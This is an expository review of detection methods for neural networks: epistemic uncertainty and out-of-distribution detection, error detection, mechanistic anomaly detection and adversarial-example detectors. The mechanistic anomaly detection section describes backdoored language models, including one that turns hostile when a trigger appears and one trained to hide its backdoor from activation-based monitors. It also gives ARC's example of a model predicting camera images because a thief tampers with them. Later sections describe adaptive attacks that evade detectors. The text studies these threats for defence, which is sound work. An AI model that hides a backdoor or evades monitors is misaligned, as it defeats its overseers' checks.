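Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot measure how unfamiliar an input is. Many researchers have hoped it would do this better than plain confidence, because it should be high wherever the training data leaves the answer open. Li and colleagues consider a classifier with unlimited training data. Only one setting of its parameters still fits the data, so the posterior over the parameters narrows to a point and the epistemic uncertainty falls to zero. If the classifier was trained only on cars and trucks, a dog would still be unfamiliar to it, but its epistemic uncertainty about the dog would be zero.

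They illustrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation, which treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. It classified airplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an ImageNet network. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it performed about as well as a single network with no uncertainty about its weights.

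The argument is weak because it assumes that the uncertainty disappears for every input. With unlimited data, the plausible networks must agree on the training distribution, but they may still disagree elsewhere. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty vanishes if the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values. It adds that the uncertainty can remain large at an OOD input, where the data doesn't constrain the answer.

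Whether epistemic uncertainty remains large on unfamiliar inputs depends on the kind of model. Suppose a classifier has one input x and computes the logit ax + b. Enough data between −1 and 1 will determine a and b, and therefore the logit at x = 1,000. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) makes the general point that a restricted class of models can lose its epistemic uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. The final layer in Li and colleagues' experiment belongs to such a class, because its logits are linear in a fixed set of features. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ensembles of whole networks.

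A Gaussian process can behave very differently. It starts from a *prior* over functions, which specifies how strongly the function's values at any two points are correlated. Suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere and the correlation between the values at x and x′ is exp(−|x − x′|). Now let unlimited data reveal the function exactly at every point between −1 and 1. At a distance d outside that interval, the remaining variance is

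1 − exp(−2d)

This is 0.86 at a distance of 1 and 0.998 at a distance of 3. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior, as *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) describes, and adding more data inside the interval does not change that. So the argument from unlimited data does not hold for epistemic uncertainty in general.

But the result depends on the prior. If the correlation is exp(−(x − x′)²) instead, the functions are so smooth that knowing one exactly on an interval determines it everywhere, so unlimited data removes the uncertainty. In a neural network, the architecture and the prior over weights indirectly determine the prior over functions. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) and the other 2021 paper both studied infinitely wide networks, whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly because they are equivalent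 to Gaussian processes. Even then, common architectures did not necessarily give high uncertainty away from the data, so poor approximations cannot fully explain low uncertainty there.

Designers can also choose the prior deliberately. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) places the prior on the unknown distribution of the data instead of on the weights. This keeps some variance in regions without data, and the amount depends on a base distribution that the designers supply.

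*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) adds a Gaussian process to an already trained robot-control model. The variance is zero at a set of reference inputs and approaches the prior variance far from them. The paper cites several direct comparisons in which single distance-aware networks matched or beat deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so this approach has practical as well as theoretical support. However, the Gaussian process measures distance between the model's internal features. If an image of a dog has the same features as a reference image of a cat, the distance and variance are both zero, whatever the prior. A distance-aware prior therefore counters the argument from unlimited data but doesn't solve the problem of overlapping features.

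High uncertainty everywhere away from the data also has a drawback. A network that generalises well gives confident, correct answers to some unfamiliar inputs, and the first of the 2021 papers argues that there is a trade-off between this ability and high uncertainty on OOD data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an extreme example, using test questions about a periodic function. The training data and the repeating pattern together determined the answer to 56% of the questions. These questions were further from the training data on average than the rest, and the members of an ensemble disagreed more about them. Distance and disagreement would therefore be worse than chance at detecting the questions with no determined answer, with AUROCs of 0.31 and 0.33.

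However, the ensemble had not learned the repeating pattern, so it was equally wrong on both groups. Rejecting the answerable questions would have discarded no correct answers from this ensemble. Whether a rejection is a mistake depends on whether engineers judge it by what a network could learn from the data or by what this network has learned.

### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Despite Li and colleagues' objections, an imperfect score can still be useful in practice. By their average figure, a threshold on the top softmax probability that rejects 5% of familiar images also rejects about a third of unfamiliar ones. That is probably worth having if using the fallback is little trouble. Aldomà and colleagues found a similar pattern in their mixture of familiar photographs and house numbers. The proportion of house numbers rose with total uncertainty, but many familiar photographs had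 equally high uncertainty, and the epistemic part of the uncertainty was not systematically higher for house numbers. An alarm is therefore some evidence that an input is unfamiliar, but so many unfamiliar inputs raise no alarm that its absence is poor evidence of familiarity.

A more direct test would compare the input's likelihood under the training distribution with its likelihood under another distribution. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend this likelihood ratio as a principled method, not merely a fix for density scores. But someone must supply the other distribution, or a stand-in for it, and the unfamiliar inputs that matter most may be ones nobody anticipated.

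Li and colleagues also point out that designers usually want a network's predictions to stay the same when only the conditions change. The better a runway network works in fog, the less useful its output is for detecting the fog. This is a defect in a novelty detector, but it may not matter if the purpose is to prevent wrong answers. Many of the ambiguous photographs rejected on the basis of output scores are ones the network is more likely to get wrong.

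Guérin and colleagues therefore proposed that detectors should be designed to catch the inputs a network gets wrong, meaning those outside its model scope, and evaluated on how well they do so. Errors are easier to define than novelty. Given labelled test images, a researcher can count the network's wrong answers without deciding how much brightening makes a photograph out-of-distribution.

Their experiments used three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of house numbers. They combined each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three came from adversarial attacks. With two network designs, this gave 54 test cases. In the median case with new classes, the simulated perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of errors. It also rejected correct answers, because the networks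 had classified a substantial share of the altered images correctly.

They then compared six real detectors in pairs across the 54 cases, once on separating familiar from unfamiliar images and once on separating correct answers from errors. The two rankings differed. A box monitor, which flags features outside the range seen in training, was clearly the best at catching errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. Clipping large activations with ReAct also helped more with catching errors than the comparison on unfamiliar images suggested. For detectors that needed a threshold, they chose the threshold that worked best on the test data, so the absolute results are probably optimistic.

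Engineers should also build a detector differently if it is meant to catch errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. An OOD detector treats every training image as familiar, including those that the network misclassifies. Engineers building an error detector have no reason to count the misclassified images as safe, and the features of these images are often outliers that make the boxes much larger. When Guérin and colleagues removed them before fitting the boxes, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were real errors stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but was consistent across the test cases, and the change takes almost no extra work.

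Error detection does not avoid the problem of overlapping features. When a network confidently labels a dog as a truck, that is also an error, and a confidence score will still miss it. An error rate measured on labelled images also depends on which images the researchers included, so the choice of unfamiliar data still matters.

Later work also supports trying to detect failures, but gives less reason to use elaborate detectors. Yang and colleagues distinguish detecting new classes from detecting failures, which also includes familiar classes under changed conditions. At detecting failures, complex detectors that had been considered state of the art did about as well as the top softmax probability, or worse. In their 2026 framework, Dario and colleagues describe OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors, but they still keep an OOD monitor alongside the one for errors.

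### Asking whether the output arose for the usual reasons

A network can also give a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to flag these cases. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally, the model predicts an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. In an abnormal case, it predicts the same image because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

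*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a much smaller example. A circuit takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if b is at least as large as both of the others, or if a equals c. For random inputs, the first condition holds about a third of the time and the second almost never. The input (7, 2, 7) contains no unusual numbers, and 1 is a common output, but the circuit outputs 1 here only because a equals c, which is rare.

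This method is meant to detect inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual. It should raise no alarm for a foggy runway that the network processes normally, which is an advantage over OOD detection. But it would presumably also miss a dog that the network labels as a cat using its ordinary cat features. The method is therefore better suited to detecting hidden behaviour than gaps in what a network has learned.

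Researchers mostly test it on *backdoors*. An attacker plants a backdoor during training, and the network then behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers can easily check whether a detector works on backdoors because they know which inputs activate the second mechanism.

Another test uses "quirky" language models, which researchers train to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions a character called Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a detector to the model's internal activations on easy Alice questions only. It then measured the Mahalanobis distance between those activations and the ones on hard questions, to see whether the distance separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions.

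A detector could succeed at this just by recognising the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names not in their training data. This made detection harder on most datasets, and much harder on many, so the original setup had probably been too easy.

With the new names, the best detector that judged one input at a time had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied widely between tasks. The average over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 on arithmetic, depending on the model and the operation, but about 0.5 on judging the sentiment of a text for both models, even though the models had learned to behave differently for the two characters. No detector worked on every task. Detection was about as good when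 the faulty rule happened to give the same answer as correct reasoning, so the detectors were not simply detecting wrong answers, though they may have been responding to the kind of character in the prompt.

These detectors all depend on the model's internal activations, and an attacker can train a model so that its activations look normal even when a backdoor is active. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid the activations altogether. They make many slightly altered copies of the network by changing its weights w at random, in a way that keeps them close to the trained values. For each copy, they record the loss on every example z in a small trusted set, and on the new input x. The correct label for x is unknown, so they use the network's original answer ŷ instead. The basic score is the average correlation between the two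 losses over the trusted set:

S(x) = average over z of Corr_w( loss(z; w), loss(x, ŷ; w) )

Suppose the network recognises airplanes by their wings. Changes to the weights that damage its wing detection will raise the loss on both trusted airplane images and a new one, so the correlation between the two losses is high. If a checkerboard pattern in the corner of the new image triggers the answer "airplane" instead, the same changes will have little effect on the loss for that image. The correlation is then low, which suggests that the network reached its answer by an unusual mechanism.

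Keenan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor, using a rating that is 0.5 for a defence with no effect and 1 for one that blocks every attack without reducing accuracy. When the attacker had altered 5% of the training images, the best version that checks one input at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. With only 0.1% altered, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59. Another version, which compares all the test inputs with one another, averaged 0.97 and 0.70, but it cannot check each input on arrival. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best rating in each case, which a real defender could not do.

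The results on language models were stronger. One model became hostile whenever the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The new method detected this with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best detector that used activations and 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, the new method reached 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best other detector. But that model was not trained to evade the new method, so the result does not show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

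The evidence that the method detects unfamiliar inputs is still preliminary. When the researchers mapped inputs to a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier by how strongly their losses correlated, images of house numbers formed separate groups. They also report competitive results on a standard OOD benchmark. The method takes much more computation than measuring a distance between features, so they suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

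There is also no agreed definition of a single mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that current tools for taking networks apart find active features, not the mechanisms that the parameters implement. Correlating losses avoids the need for a precise definition, but it requires trusted examples on which the network gave the right answer for the right reason, and a correct label shows only that the answer was right. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview from the Alignment Research Center, includes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the center's plan.

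## Detecting manipulated inputs, and why it is nearly as hard as resisting them

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers have proposed many detectors that look for measurable traces the alteration might leave. Detection also seems easier than resistance, because a detector only has to reject the altered photograph, while a resistant classifier has to label it correctly.

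### What detectors look for

The most direct method is to make an adversarial version of each training image and train a classifier to distinguish the altered images from the unaltered ones. In 2017, Grosse and colleagues added an extra class for altered images to the original network, Gong and colleagues trained a separate network, and Metzen and colleagues trained one that takes its input from the original network's intermediate layers. All three learn from known attacks, so they rely on future attacks leaving similar traces.

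Other detectors apply *statistical tests* to the image or its features. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that altered images of handwritten digits had unusually large weights on the last patterns, which contribute little to ordinary digits. Feinman and colleagues proposed using kernel density estimation, which averages the similarity between an image's features and those of training images in the predicted class, and flagging images with a low average.

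*Feature squeezing* simplifies an input, classifies both the original and the simplified version, and flags the input if the outputs differ notably (*Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity*, 2024). Reducing the number of colour levels from 256 to 8, for instance, merges each run of 32 neighbouring values into one, so most changes of 4 or less disappear. A dog still looks like a dog with eight levels, so the network should classify both versions alike. If the prediction moves from 90% cat to 85% dog, the original label probably depended on fine detail that an attacker could have added. The method needs no examples of attacks, but it assumes that the attacker's change won't survive the simplification.

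A fourth idea uses a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose no alteration available to the attacker can shift the gap between two logits by more than 6, and the correct class leads by 5 on the original image. A wrong class can then lead the correct one by at most 1 on the altered image, so a narrow lead is suspicious. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) turns this into a detector with a mathematical guarantee. The guaranteed version needs the original image, which a deployed detector never has, so the paper also develops approximations that work without it.

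### Testing a whole batch

A detector can also check whether a batch of recent images comes from the same distribution as a trusted reference set. Signs of manipulation too weak to detect in one image may be detectable across fifty. Grosse and colleagues proposed this in 2017 using *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares the two sets' average positions in a space defined by pairwise similarities.

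The threshold comes from a *permutation test*. The detector pools the two sets, shuffles them, splits them again into sets of the original sizes and recomputes the score. If the batch is clean, the real split is one more random split. With 99 shuffles, the detector flags the batch if four or fewer of them score at least as high as the real split, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. This guarantee holds only if clean batches come from the same distribution as the reference set.

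Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD needs large batches because it responds mainly to a shift in the average, while attacks also change how features spread out and how they react to noise. Their detector, USAD, combines two other measures:

- *Variance discrepancy* compares the spread of the features in the two sets. With the similarity function they use, the spread is one minus the average similarity between pairs of images. If it is 0.4 for the reference set and 0.2 for the batch, the discrepancy is (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04.
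- *Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy* adds random noise to each image 200 times, records how its features vary together, and compares these records between the two sets.

Zhou and colleagues describe the two measures as global and local uncertainty, but neither is epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense of disagreement between plausible networks.

In the main tests on CIFAR-10, every image in the batch was adversarial, with each colour value changed by at most 4 on the scale from 0 to 255 (usually written 4/255). At a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, USAD flagged essentially every batch of ten images, while an earlier MMD detector flagged 29% and the best MMD variant flagged 75%. When the attack also tried to lower USAD's score, USAD still flagged 82% of batches of ten and all batches of thirty. The combination mattered, because the detection rate for variance discrepancy alone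 fell from 100% to 19% on batches of ten.

A second adaptive attack did much better. USAD flagged only 45% of batches, even though each contained fifty altered images. PFD, a recent detector that judges images one at a time, caught none of the altered images. The attack aimed to change the images as little as possible, and its changes had an average L2 size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1) of 0.072. By comparison, a limit of 4/255 on each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image allows an L2 size of up to 0.87. USAD's resistance to informed attackers therefore depends heavily on which attack they use.

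An attacker can also hide a few altered images among ordinary ones. The table shows how often USAD flagged mixed batches when the attack limit was 8/255 and the attacker ignored the detector.

| Share of adversarial images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

Halving the adversarial share requires roughly four times as much data for the same detection rate. Enlarging the batch helps less and less if the reference set stays the same size (100 images here). USAD may suit an online service that receives many queries from one account, but it would be of little use in a car that encounters a single altered stop sign.

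Batch tests also respond to harmless changes. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs of the same ten classes, the two measures raised false alarms on 8% and 10% of batches instead of 5%. When the thresholds were raised to bring this rate down to 1%, each measure still caught more than 99% of fully adversarial batches, though the attack again wasn't designed to evade the detector. An alarm doesn't identify the altered images, but the service can rank images by their contribution to the score, slow down the account that sent them, or pass them to a detector that uses more computation.

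### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

Most of these ideas and the standard warning about them are almost a decade old. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker. A *zero-knowledge* attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A *perfect-knowledge* attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters, and tries to fool it and the classifier together. A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data.

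The table gives the results for eight of the ten. "Digits" means MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and "photographs" means CIFAR-10. The larger the change an attacker has to make, the better the protection.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacks | caught 98.5% on digits; on photographs, 70% with 40% false alarms | always succeeded on digits, with changes 10% larger |
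| Separate network | caught 98% on digits | always succeeded on digits, with changes about 10% larger |
| Network on intermediate layers | caught 81% on photographs, with 28% false alarms | succeeded on photographs, with changes 34% larger |
| PCA of the image | worked on digits, found no difference on photographs | succeeded on digits |
| PCA of hidden layers | caught 62% on digits with 37% false alarms, and 56% on photographs with 40% | no test needed |
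| MMD on batches | failed with 100 digits and with 10,000 photographs | no test needed |
| Kernel density | worked on digits, failed on photographs | succeeded on digits, with changes 86% larger |
| Blurring the image | undid 80% of the weaker attacks | succeeded, with no larger changes |

An attacker who knew how a detector worked could evade any of the ten on photographs with changes too small for people to see. Attacks not designed to evade the detectors still defeated several of them, because the original papers had tested against weaker attacks. For example, the detector network attached to intermediate layers caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of stronger ones, with many more false alarms.

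Some detectors had worked for reasons that had little to do with attacks. Images in the digit set have black borders, which attacks tended to brighten slightly. One detector used the last PCA components, which consist almost entirely of border pixels, so it was responding to a peculiarity of the dataset. An attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged, and the photographs contained no such signal. The kernel density detector did even worse on photographs, rating the altered image as more normal than the original in 80% of cases.

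Keeping the detector secret gave little protection. Attackers with limited knowledge succeeded against the extra-class detector 98% of the time, the same rate as against an unprotected network, and their changes to the input were only 4% larger.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers must test a detector against an adaptive attacker. They also asked researchers to report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, preferably with the detection rate at 1% false alarms, to test on more than handwritten digits, and to release their code. (The designers of seven of the ten detectors had not released theirs.)

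However, an adaptive test can miss a detector's weaknesses if the attack is too weak. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a detector based on Monte Carlo dropout failed, but their second succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first, the detector would have seemed fairly secure. Designers who test their own detectors have little incentive to keep trying after an attack fails.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. It presents a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, and tests it on three classifiers using an adaptive attack its designers built themselves. An attack counted as defeated if the classifier was right or the detector raised an alarm. One classifier defeated 56% of attacks without the detector and 83% with it. Another went from 7% to 77%, so nearly all of its resistance came from the detector. These figures could reflect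 a strong detector or a weak attack, and the test cannot distinguish the two. A reader who doubts them could try to build a better attack, which may take weeks, or ask what else would have to be true if the figures were right.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a theorem that helps with the second approach. Anyone with a detector that is robust to changes up to a distance ε can use it to build an extremely slow classifier that is robust up to ε/2. Researchers know much more about how robust a classifier can be, so they can judge a claim about a detector by whether the classifier it implies is plausible.

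To state this exactly, let f be a classifier that can also reject an input, which we write as the output ⊥. Let x be an ordinary input with the correct label y, and let d be a measure of distance between inputs. The *robust risk with detection* at distance ε is

R_det(f, ε) = E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E averages over ordinary inputs. An input counts as a failure if f rejects or mislabels the unaltered version, or if f accepts and mislabels at least one altered version within distance ε. Because rejecting an unaltered input counts as a failure, a detector that rejects everything fails on every input.

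A classifier g that cannot reject has the simpler *robust risk*

R(g, ε) = E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ g(x̂) ≠ y } ]

In both cases, robust accuracy is one minus the risk. The theorem states that for any detector f there is a classifier g with R(g, ε/2) ≤ R_det(f, ε), whose error rate on unaltered inputs is no higher than f's. Given an input x̂ that an attacker may have altered, g works as follows:

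1. Run f on x̂. If f accepts it, return f's label.
2. If f rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return f's label for that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

To see why this works, take an ordinary input x that f handles correctly up to distance ε, and suppose an attacker moves it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If f accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search in step 2 cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x. The search may return a different accepted input x′, but by the triangle inequality

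d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ also lies within ε of x, where f either rejects or gives the right label. Since f accepts x′, it labels x′ correctly. Therefore, if f handles an input correctly under perturbations of size up to ε, g classifies that input correctly under perturbations of size up to ε/2, and the inequality between the risks follows.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose x = 0 is a picture of a cat and ε = 4. The detector outputs "cat" from −1 to 1 and "dog" from 5 upwards, and rejects everything else. The classifier built from it searches within ε/2 = 2 of its input for a point the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. If the attacker moves the picture to 2, the search covers 0 to 4, where the detector accepts only cats. If the attacker moves it to 3, the search covers 1 to 5 and may return the dog at 5, although the detector would have rejected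 3. The detector can therefore detect changes up to 4, but the classifier is only guaranteed to undo changes up to 2.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111, and noise flips some of the digits. Flipping one or two digits never turns one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver corrects errors by picking the nearest valid message, which works for only one error. If 000 becomes 010, the nearest valid message is still 000, but if it becomes 011, the receiver wrongly picks 111. In Tramèr's construction, accepted inputs correspond to valid messages, and the search in step 2 finds a nearby accepted input.

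As a result, some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For example, earlier work proved that for certain tasks, any classifier with high ordinary accuracy must have poor robust accuracy. The theorem implies the same trade-off for detectors, at twice the distance.

### The converse and its cost

Conversely, one can turn a classifier g with robust risk β at ε/2 into a detector with robust risk at most β at ε. The detector rejects an input unless g gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of it.

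Suppose g is robust at x up to ε/2, and an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε away. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. Because g is robust at x, it labels the midpoint correctly. If the detector accepts x̂, x̂ has the same label as the midpoint, so that label is correct too.

This detector rejects every unaltered photograph for which g's label changes somewhere within ε/2, even if g labels the photograph itself correctly. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs therefore equals g's robust accuracy. *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website that copies part of a robustness leaderboard, lists a 2023 network with 93.27% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.07% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255. The construction would turn this network into a detector with a robust accuracy of at least 71.07% at 16/255, but the detector would answer only 71.07% of unaltered photographs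 correctly, 22 percentage points fewer than the network does. The original theorem involves no such loss of accuracy.

### What fourteen papers implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Some papers gave only error rates, so he estimated a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting the rates of missed attacks, false alarms and ordinary misclassifications from 100%. He then compared the result with the robust accuracy of the best classifier at half the distance.

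For example, the reported results of a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues amount to a robust accuracy of at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. If those results held against every attack, the theorem would imply that there is a slow classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at a distance of 1.45. That is more than double the 30% achieved by the best classifier at that distance, an improvement the detector's designers did not mention.

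In 12 of the 14 cases, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. The table shows some of these 12 and one of the two exceptions, a detector by Roth and colleagues. It also includes a detector by Raghuram and colleagues, who had tested it against adaptive attacks.

| Detector | Images | Attack limit | Implied accuracy at half the limit | Best classifier there in 2022 |
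|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per value | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 per value | 76% | 30% |

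Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, so their authors may never have meant to claim robustness against every attack. Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case, and the survey shows that they are very poor ones. Testing with an adaptive attack didn't always give a better estimate. On handwritten digits, Raghuram and colleagues allowed changes up to an L2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that limit, an attacker could often replace the digit with a genuine image of another one, which no detector could distinguish from an unmanipulated input. The reported accuracy of at least 74% therefore almost certainly reflects a weak attack.

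The theorem doesn't prove that any of these detectors fail, since their designers could have made a breakthrough without noticing. But many of the methods were simple statistical tests on a network's features, and other researchers later broke several of them with stronger attacks, so failure is more likely than a breakthrough.

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison, because their robustness figures come from proofs and cannot result from a weak attack. A certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. By the converse, this implies that a slow detector could reach 39% at 8/255, where an efficient certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37%. At double those limits, the figures were 33% and 32%. The figures need not have agreed, because slow methods could plausibly certify more inputs than fast ones. The agreement suggests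 that a detector offers a real but limited advantage, at best protection against changes about twice as large as those a classifier can resist.

### The comparison with current classifiers

Classifiers have improved since 2022, so the same check needs newer figures. RobustBench, the main leaderboard, ranks classifiers by accuracy under standardised attacks. In 2023, *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues) gave 66.6% as the best result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists 71.1% for the 2023 network mentioned above, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues first.

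A claim that a new detector has a robust accuracy much higher than 71% at a distance of 16/255 should therefore be treated with the same scepticism as a claim that a classifier beats the leaderboard. A claim of 77% at 8/255 would be less surprising, since a classifier already had 79% at 4/255 in 2022. Robust accuracy is impossible to judge without knowing the distance.

Some of the old claims still look implausible. The Mahalanobis detector's results imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. Because robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit grows, that classifier would also have at least 81% at 8/255, well above the 71.1% of the 2023 network. The comparison for Miller and colleagues' detector can't be updated directly, because the leaderboard's L2 ranking uses a distance of 0.5, about a third of 1.45. That ranking is also much smaller, with 20 CIFAR-10 models compared with 98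 at 8/255, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). But nothing in the progress at 8/255 suggests that accuracy at 1.45 has risen from 30% to 75%.

### Where the theorem stops

The classifier in the theorem is far too slow to use, because step 2 searches every input within ε/2 and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for a deep network. A remarkable detector could therefore be credible if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, but Tramèr doubts that they can. Robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computation, and on CIFAR-10 the usual training method already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The construction uses the same trained detector and no extra training data, and its unlimited computation happens only at runtime.

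There is now some evidence that computation at runtime can help. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task for which a defence that does extra work after seeing the input is provably stronger than any fixed model published in advance with the same training budget. The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions, and the task is artificial, with inputs that can have many valid answers. They also cite experiments in which language models resisted attacks better when they had more computation for reasoning. These results weaken the general assumption that runtime computation cannot improve robustness, but they provide little evidence about classifying photographs, where Tramèr applied it.

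The theorem also requires the size of a change to behave like a distance, or *metric*, because the proof uses the triangle inequality, which the size of a printed patch can violate. Suppose we measure a change by the area, in pixels, of the smallest square that covers all the altered pixels. In a 32-by-32 image, altering a 5-by-5 square in one corner has size 25, and so does altering another in the opposite corner. The smallest square that covers both is the whole image, with a size of 1,024, far more than 25 + 25. So even if a patch detector is very good, this proof doesn't let us conclude anything about classifiers.

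The theorem also does not cover detectors that use many inputs at once, because its function f judges each input separately. Zhou and colleagues accept that detecting single adversarial images is nearly as hard as classifying them, and present USAD as a way to make reliable decisions about batches instead of deciding about individual images. Palumbo and colleagues went further and let the classifier learn from the unlabelled test images, including altered ones, before labelling or rejecting each of them. They used Tramèr's converse to design the method, which reached a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the time. However, the system needs the test images before it can adapt to them, and a landing aircraft does not have them in advance.

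Robust risk counts an input as a failure if a successful alteration exists, whether or not a real attacker could find it. A detector can therefore have a very high robust risk and still catch almost all attacks by people who don't know about it, as the extra-class detector did on handwritten digits. Relying on this for long would be unwise, though, because the limited-knowledge attackers of 2017 could evade a detector by knowing only what kind it was.

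## Whether uncertainty and novelty scores reveal manipulated inputs

If an uncertainty or novelty score also flagged manipulated inputs, a system that already computes one would get some protection from attackers at no extra cost. There is a simple argument that epistemic uncertainty should do this:

1. Adversarial inputs lie away from natural data.
2. Epistemic uncertainty is high away from natural data, because the training data does not determine the answer there.
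3. Adversarial inputs therefore have high epistemic uncertainty, and a threshold on it will catch them.

Several papers from 2017 and 2018 proposed detectors based on this reasoning. Each premise is true of some inputs, but an attacker can look for an input for which either premise is false.

### Where adversarial inputs lie

The first premise is the off-manifold hypothesis. Random pixel values almost always look like static, so natural photographs make up only a thin slice, or *manifold*, of all possible images. Training determines a network's answers on this slice, and elsewhere the network extrapolates. According to the hypothesis, an attack moves an image slightly off the slice, to a point where the extrapolation is wrong. Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues called this a prevalent explanation in *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021).

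Smith and Gal list three other explanations for adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they are scattered among ordinary inputs like the rational numbers among the reals, present everywhere but very unlikely to occur. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the nearly linear response of network layers, which lets many small changes add up. Tanay and Griffin pointed to class boundaries that tilt sharply towards the data. Smith and Gal consider many of these ideas compatible with the off-manifold hypothesis, so evidence for one of them need not be evidence against that hypothesis.

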